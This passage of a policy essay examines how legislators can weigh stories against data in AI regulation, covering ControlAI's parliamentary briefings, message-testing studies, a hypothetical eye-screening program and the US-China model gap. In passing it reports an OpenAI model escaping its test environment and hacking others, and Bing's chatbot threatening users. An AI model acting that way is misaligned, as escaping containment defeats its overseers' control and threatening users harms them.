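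Some risks are easier to tell stories about than others, which can also distort priorities. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one interviewee said that books on superintelligence contain "wonderful stories", but that this doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk. Vivid stories may not achieve much, either. In the climate experiment reported in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, the letters raised parents' empathy but did not make the future seem less uncertain to them.

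### Briefing the UK Parliament

The campaign group ControlAI relies less on scenarios than one might expect. Its adviser Leticia García Martínez briefed parliamentarians in London and in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) advises against opening with an AI that escapes its makers, because the listener has no reason to believe a stranger. The briefings open with a one-sentence statement from 2023, in which leading scientists and AI executives called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Parliamentarians read the list of names before they hear the explanation. This is an appeal to authority, but it also contains a small story about people building a technology they fear.

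ControlAI then asked parliamentarians to back a campaign statement that cites the warning and calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Staff and members of Parliament had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but one in three of those briefed by May 2025 signed. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that there had been 140 first briefings and the campaign had more than 100 supporters by February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported more than 125 supporters in July.

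These figures can't show how persuasive the briefings were, because only people willing to meet a campaigner attended and there was no comparison group. About 70 briefings had produced some 24 supporters by May 2025, while the next 70 coincided with more than 75 new ones. García Martínez attributes the faster growth to constituents who sent e-mails and supporters who introduced their colleagues. Many of the later supporters may have signed because people they trusted already had.

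The campaign did reach parliamentary business. A transcript on the website Parallel Parliament (2026) shows Lord Fairfax thanking ControlAI for helping him prepare the speech that opened a Lords debate on AI in January 2026. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, ControlAI also drafted a bill against superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, though such bills rarely become law. This help is the legislative subsidy that Hall and Deardorff described. An objection to technology companies drafting bills for friendly legislators would apply here too. ControlAI defends itself by saying that the other side has far more resources, and García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists at Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in the United States in 2024.

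### Message tests

Some critics of extinction warnings fear that they draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether they do with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a catastrophe. Others read about AI's present harms, such as bias, or about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

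The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of significance after correction for multiple tests (*p* = .051). The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop.

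*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this doesn't show how institutions' agendas and funding are affected. A person can worry about extinction without worrying less about chatbots, but a subcommittee that spends an afternoon on extinction can't use that time to discuss chatbots.

Warning of extinction is also a poor way to rouse the public, according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 1,063 Americans saw sets of four messages, drawn from 18, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Of six themes, jobs did best, children came second and extinction came last. The method only ranks messages against each other, so the worst could still persuade some people. Each message was also just a line of text, whereas British parliamentarians signed a statement about extinction after a 45-minute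 meeting.

A longer argument may be more persuasive. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk by Soares, who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. The median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this overstates the change, because people chose among broad ranges and 61 per cent did not change their answer. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Among the 15 people who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The study had no control group, the speaker co-wrote it, and the audience had chosen to come.

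A real incident may persuade people more than a warning from someone important. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that rated scripts as they listened. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which convinced many liberals but not conservatives. In August, it described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others (the Hugging Face incident). Listeners then found future catastrophes much more plausible. Engagious changed other parts of the script too and gives no number of participants, so the size of the effect is unknown.

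Pralle and Thorson (2026), in *The Effects of Policy Success Versus Failure Narratives*, showed people short videos about the success or failure of one of three public policies. Both kinds made the issue seem more important, but the failure videos also made viewers more cynical about the government's ability to deal with it. A critic who tells senators that Congress failed on social media may therefore draw attention to chatbots but weaken listeners' faith in regulation. Some liberals in the Engagious groups already doubted that officials would enforce the rules, and one asked who was "regulating the regulators".

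All these tests used members of the public. The nearest evidence on officials is still Schiff and Schiff's 2021 e-mail experiment. Nobody seems to have tested extinction warnings on legislators in a randomized experiment.

### What a storyteller owes the audience

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend telling vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". They reason that people judge how often something happens by how easily they can recall an example, and they acknowledge that a tragic case can make an outcome seem more common than it is. The advice therefore depends on the audience making a mistake that the speaker can foresee.

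Suppose a patients' group opposes the eye program and brings Walter to the committee. The program labeled his scan healthy, and he lost part of his sight. His story is true, but senators may conclude from it that clinics should go back to relying on doctors, who missed 22 cases in 100, while the program misses nine. If the group left out those rates, it would mislead the committee, just as the executive would if she mentioned only Rosa.

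Speakers who use a case should at least explain how they found it and how common such cases are, or admit that nobody knows. If they use a scenario, they should say whether it is a forecast or an illustration, and where any probability comes from. A probability of extinction looks like a statistic but is a judgement. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2, Hubinger said more than 10 per cent within a decade, and the Harvard audience began at 50. García Martínez advises campaigners to be open about how certain they are, but ControlAI gives no range in its campaign statement and says flatly that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security".

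After an editorial in *Nature* dismissed talk of extinction as "fearmongering", *Big bang, low bar* answered that the worse an outcome would be, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This argument is sound, but it makes honesty about probability more important, because a speaker who can justify concern with a low probability has no need to make it seem high.

Campaigners also reply that careful numbers get little attention. García Martínez writes that research on its own "seldom gets the message out" to members whose small teams have no time to read it, and Graeber and colleagues found that people forget statistics faster than stories. An advocate who thinks lives are at stake may decide that exaggeration is better than silence, but advocates can also persuade without exaggerating. Adding a map to one boy's story roughly halved legislators' objections in Niederdeppe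 and colleagues' experiment, and Engagious' most persuasive script described a real event. García Martínez also warns that campaigners who change their message to suit each listener lose the trust of all of them.

The patients' group could keep Walter in its testimony and give both error rates. If the program does worse with old cameras and his clinic had one, his case would still support requiring a doctor to check scans from those cameras. But the group would have to give up its argument for abandoning the program.

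## How can a legislator weigh testimony that rests on a story?

The senators on the fictional committee have now heard about Rosa, whose sight the eye program saved, and Walter, whose damage it missed. Both stories are true. Researchers disagree about how much the senators would lose by ignoring both and waiting for data.

In December 2016, when Americans were debating changes to public health insurance, the economists Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein argued for using data in a blog post. They warned that a compelling anecdote may not reflect what the population needs, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's summary, *Rigorous research, not anecdotes, should guide Obamacare debate*. They wrote that stories can "just as easily lead us in the wrong direction as the right one", according to the text republished by the doctors' campaign group PNHP.

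Patients' stories could suggest that Medicaid either reduces or increases emergency room use. One patient might see a doctor earlier and stay out of hospital, while another might go to the emergency room more often because it no longer costs her much. In 2008, Oregon gave out places in Medicaid by lottery, so researchers could compare winners with losers. They found that coverage increased emergency visits, which nobody could have learned by collecting patients' stories.

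Medical anthropologists objected in *The anecdote insult or why health policy needs stories*. The paper questions what the two economists meant by rigour and defends stories as a way to learn how a policy affects individuals and communities.

Epstein, Heidt and Farina (2014) make a more detailed case for stories in *The Value of Words*. They ran Regulation Room, a website where the public could comment on federal agencies' proposed rules. On some rules, up to 95 per cent of the commenters had never taken part in the process before. The researchers coached commenters to give reasons and back up their facts, but people kept telling stories. They came to think that many of these stories contained "situated knowledge", meaning what people know from living with whatever a rule would change.

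The two sides were mostly answering different questions, and a legislator needs answers to both. Baicker and Finkelstein asked what a policy does to a whole population, and Epstein and colleagues asked what an agency had overlooked.

### What one case can show

A single true case can show that something is possible. In the discussion of a rule requiring electronic logs in trucks, one driver said he had run out of legal driving time 16 miles from home and had to wait ten hours on an exit ramp in Montana. If he was telling the truth, a rule meant to keep tired drivers off the road can strand a driver near home.

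A case can also show how something happens. When the Department of Transportation proposed new rights for air passengers during long delays on the tarmac, a commenter who said he was a commercial pilot explained how airlines pay their crews. If a two-hour flight waits two and a half hours and then takes off, most airlines pay the crew for four and a half hours, but if it returns to the gate, they pay for two at most, so crews lose money by going back. The agency could check this against airline contracts without trusting the pilot.

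Some stories reveal disagreement within a group that seems united. Organisations for people with visual disabilities strongly supported a plan to make airport check-in kiosks accessible. One visually impaired traveller opposed it because they expected airlines to employ fewer ticket agents, who arranged help getting to the gate.

Finally, a story can convey what an experience is like. Truck drivers with clean records resented equipment that the department had previously required only of flagrant offenders. Their resentment is a real harm, although it is hard to quantify. Dillon and Craig, who propose "storylistening" as a way to gather narrative evidence for public decisions, also say that stories can contribute points of view and identities.

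Rosa's case offers a little of each. It shows that the program can catch damage in a county with no eye doctor, and how it does so. It also gives senators some idea of what losing her sight would have meant to her as a bus driver.

### What one case cannot show

Rosa's case can't show what caused her good outcome. Even without the program, her eyes might have stayed healthy until a later check-up, with the same result. To find out, researchers would have to compare people the program examined with similar people it didn't. A patient who recovers after a treatment can honestly but wrongly credit it. *Using narratives to impact health policy-making* mentions a breast cancer therapy that policymakers agreed to fund after hearing patients' stories, and that later proved ineffective.

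A single case also cannot show what a law would do. The stranded driver's story showed a drawback of electronic logs, but not whether the logs would prevent more crashes than they caused. The senators would need to know how many clinics would stop using the eye program if it required a licence, and how many of its errors the licence would prevent.

Above all, a single case can't show how common something is. The same review warns that tragic stories may lead policymakers to favour cancer and HIV over heart disease, which can impose an equal or larger burden. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that stories raise questions about truth, typicality and interpretation. They argue that statistics raise the same questions, but that officials already have accepted ways to check statistics. A useful way to check a story is to ask how the witness found the case.

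### How the witness found the case

Suppose a million people use a chatbot and nobody knows how often it causes serious harm. The rate might be 1 in 10,000, or about 100 victims, or it might be 1 in 100, or about 10,000 victims. As with the three families at the Senate hearing, an advocate could find a victim to testify in either case, so a legislator can't use the testimony to tell which rate is more likely.

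Now suppose committee staff choose one user at random and learn that the chatbot harmed him. The chance of this is 1 in 10,000 at the lower rate and 1 in 100 at the higher rate, so the result is 100 times as likely at the higher rate. A senator who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should now be 99 per cent sure of the higher one. If she first gave the higher rate only a 1 in 1,000 chance, she should now give it about a 9 per cent chance.

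Most witnesses fall between these extremes. If the share of users harmed is *r* and an advocate can search among *n* users, her chance of finding at least one victim is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| Users the advocate can search | Chance of finding a victim if the rate is 1 in 10,000 | Chance if the rate is 1 in 100 | How strongly a victim favours the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% | 100 to 1 |
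| 100 | 1% | 63% | 64 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 10% | Almost 100% | 11 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | Almost 100% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 1 to 1 |

A school counsellor who knows 100 pupils who use the chatbot, and has seen it harm one of them, can give much better evidence of the rate of harm than a campaign that asked the whole country for victims. This assumes she came forward for some reason other than having seen a victim. If the campaign contacted thousands of counsellors and brought the one with a victim, her case is no more informative than any other the campaign might have found.

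The same calculation applies to success stories, which companies are especially well placed to find. A firm with records of a million users can find someone like Rosa even if its product rarely helps anyone. Unlike the advocate in Bardhi and Bobkova's model, the firm can look at users' outcomes before it chooses whose story to tell.

Senators can learn more from the number of cases. If the campaign brings 500 victims and staff verify them, the lower rate is almost certainly wrong, because it predicts only about 100. If a well-funded campaign with access to all million users finds no victims, the harm is probably rarer than 1 in 10,000, unless victims are unwilling to speak or don't know that the chatbot harmed them.

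### Testing a claim about China

A legislator can break down claims about national rivalry in a similar way. Consider a hypothetical bill that requires 30 days of outside testing before a company releases its most powerful model. A witness says the bill will cause the United States to lose its lead over China in AI. To assess the claim, a senator needs to know how large the lead is, whether the rule would slow any company down and by how much, and whether that delay would be enough to lose the lead.

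Recent estimates of the lead vary. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares proprietary models with open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best public models. Other measures give longer gaps.

| Source | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
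| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro against proprietary models | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, a research group | The best open-weight models against the best closed ones, on average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison | The same, on tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| The same comparison | The same, on tests with private questions | 8–10 months |
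| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, May 2026 | China against the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities | 6–12 months |

The private tests may show a longer gap because developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen. Amodei's estimate comes from Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), which reports that Moonshot released a powerful new model, Kimi K3, ten weeks after he gave it. Any estimate may be out of date by the time a committee votes.

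The choice of comparison also matters. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis when it came out in October. Three leading American models scored 53, and only one model scored higher, at 58. A witness could truthfully have called Kimi the second-best model in the world. Measured by time instead, Kimi was 93 days behind the best public models. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, so China is ahead among open-weight models.

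The three-month figure leaves out models that companies have built but not released, Chinese models whose makers keep the weights private, and computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it could not meet demand. That suggests China is further behind than the scores imply. But other organisations can run an open-weight model on their own computers, so Moonshot's shortage limits the model's spread less than it would if the model were closed.

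Whether the rule slows anyone depends on what companies do during the 30 days. If they can run the outside tests alongside their own, the delay will be shorter. They might also keep using the new model internally to build the next one, which would delay the public release without slowing research. Raschka's measure would then shrink from 93 days to 63 even though American companies had lost no ground in research, and the witness could cite the drop as proof that the rule had done harm.

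In the worst case for the rule, each round of testing halts work on the next model while Chinese developers carry on as before. The lead would then shrink by 30 days with each model and disappear with the fourth. If each round delayed work by only five days, the lead would last for 18 models. Chinese developers might also slow down if they learn from American releases. A witness who has estimated the delay should be able to say how many days it would last and which work would stop.

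Losing the lead may not mean losing the race, depending on what the witness means by winning. If the goal is to sell AI to businesses, price may matter more than a month's delay. In the Axios article, an investor predicts that open-source models will eventually handle 95 per cent of companies' queries, and Mozilla's technology chief says cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less. *Interconnects*' "My bets on open models, mid-2026" (2026) likewise treats the long-term contest as more about economics than ability, and says that "China will assuredly catch us" spreads because it is a simple story. If the goal is to stay ahead in cyberattack and defence, a month might matter much more, and a general score is the wrong measure of the lead.

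### Help from staff and public bodies

Few legislators have time to do this for every witness, but their staff can help. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) describes his experiment with briefings, which he ran while interning for a bipartisan caucus on veterans' affairs in a state legislature. He randomly assigned each of 76 legislators to be briefed on four of 16 bills about veterans. He explained the problem each bill addressed, its cost and how it would change the law.

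Legislators cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1 per cent of the others. The effect was about the same for bills that reached the floor, which everyone would have heard about, so the briefings did more than remind people that a bill existed.

Zelizer's briefing criticised one bill that contained a serious drafting error. Among legislators he briefed on it, 62 per cent cosponsored the bill and 76 per cent voted for it, compared with 78 and 93 per cent of other legislators. The sponsor had corrected the error before the vote. Only about 20 legislators received this briefing, and Zelizer singled out the bill afterwards, so this is tentative evidence that a briefing can reduce support for a bad bill as well as increase support for a good one.

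Briefings are a limited remedy for misleading stories. Zelizer did not test whether a briefing can undo the effect of a story. Most of the briefings' effect came from legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's bills. The bills were also uncontroversial, and Zelizer had no competition because none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. But the benefits may spread to officemates. In a further analysis, legislators who shared an office with someone he had briefed responded nearly 80 per cent as strongly as if he had briefed them directly.

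Legislators can also learn to judge evidence themselves. In March 2016, at the Massachusetts Senate's request, the Milbank Memorial Fund (2016), a health foundation, helped run a workshop on how to tell good research from bad. Such training would be useful to officials like the mayors and councillors who found weak studies as persuasive as strong ones.

Opposing witnesses help less if each only tells a story. Rosa and Walter give the senators two unusual cases but no measure of how often such cases happen. The chair could instead ask both sides the same factual question, such as how often the program misses damage in photographs from older cameras. If their answers differ, staff will know which figure to check.

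Written questions after the hearing work well for this kind of checking because the company has time to find the figure and no excuse to guess. If the company replies that it has never measured the miss rate on older cameras, that is still useful for the senators to know.

Legislators can learn from a witness's disclosed interests why she might exaggerate, but not whether she has. On current House forms, witnesses report money and positions. A committee could add questions about how the witness found each person in her testimony and whether anyone paid that person.

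Public technical bodies can supply evidence that no witness has a stake in. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluates the risks of advanced models. The International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews research for governments. The 2025 edition separated harms that were already happening, such as scams and fake intimate images, from risks for which there was only partial evidence, such as AI-assisted hacking and loss of control over AI.

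But independence is hard to secure. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy (2025)* proposes a role for a leading AI research conference, but Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers there in 2023.

### Does demanding evidence favour companies?

That count of papers comes from *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which argues that demanding too much evidence before regulating can protect industry and delay action. Companies hold most of the data about their products and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong.

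Companies may also avoid creating evidence of harm. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's e-mail about a design flaw could later help someone sue the company. If legislators regulate only after they see proof of harm, a company that keeps no records of harm is safer from regulation than one that keeps them.

Past evidence can also be falsely reassuring. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986, and engineers took those successes as a reason to discount warnings. Casper and colleagues fear that a record of few AI disasters could mislead people in the same way.

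A legislator can also compare recent arguments with older ones. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 2024, several members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047 partly because they saw little scientific evidence of the disasters it was meant to prevent. The resemblance should make legislators cautious, but it doesn't prove that the members were wrong. People may ask for more evidence to delay a law or because the evidence is thin.

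Demanding less evidence can also favour companies. *Political dynamics promoting the incremental regulation of secondhand smoke* studied smoking restrictions in New South Wales, Australia. Several people interviewed for the study said that anecdotes about lost jobs and business weakened the influence of scientific and economic research that supported smoking bans.

Casper and colleagues propose distinguishing rules about what companies may do, which they call substantive regulation, from rules about how they do it, which they call process regulation. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, and a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

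They list 15 such measures, including registering powerful models with the government, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. By their count, a government institute for AI was the only one the United States had fully adopted as of February 2025. California's SB 53 has since added several others for the largest developers in that state.

Casper and colleagues' argument is convincing for cheap requirements such as registration. They call the burden of extra paperwork negligible next to the possible harms, but an independent risk assessment costs more than paperwork. Companies may also fill their reports with vague warnings, as Andreessen Horowitz predicted they would under SB 1047. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily, but that answer is weaker for smaller firms.

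*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 other researchers, argued that policies involving a heavy commitment should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues, who made the article one of their main targets, called its recommendations too vague to act on. They also found that five of its 17 authors had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect, including Meta. Such ties don't make the article's argument wrong, but a legislator reading it should know about them.

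In 2025, all 17, joined by three others, set out a more detailed position and listed their outside interests. They accepted that people have used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and that law should help to produce evidence. They recommended:

- testing models before release, and publishing who paid the testers and how much access they had
- making large AI companies tell the public more about their safety practices
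- collecting reports of harm after release
- protecting outside researchers who probe a model's safeguards in good faith

The two groups now agree on most of what a legislature should do first, but they still differ on how to choose which companies must comply. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on a model's cost or the computing used to train it, at least for process rules, because the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. Bommasani's group warns against relying entirely on such thresholds because they measure risk poorly.

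Bommasani's group also favours "if-then" rules, which set out in advance what the government will do if certain evidence appears. The senators could use one for the eye program. Clinics would report every missed case and false alarm, along with the number of scans, because an error count means little without the total. If the program missed more cases than doctors did on any common type of camera, a licence would become compulsory. Senators who believed Rosa's story and those who believed Walter's could both vote for that bill, because neither group would have to concede the facts first.

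### Questions for any witness

1. How did you find this person, and how many people did you have to choose from?
2. How many people have used the product, and how many had a result like this one, good or bad?
3. What would probably have happened to this person without the product?
4. Which event in your story would this bill have changed, and how do you know?
5. If you say the bill will cause delay or cost, how many days or dollars, and for whom?
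6. Who produced your figures, who paid for them, and can someone independent check the data?
7. What do you or your employer stand to gain if the committee does as you ask?
8. What evidence would change your mind?
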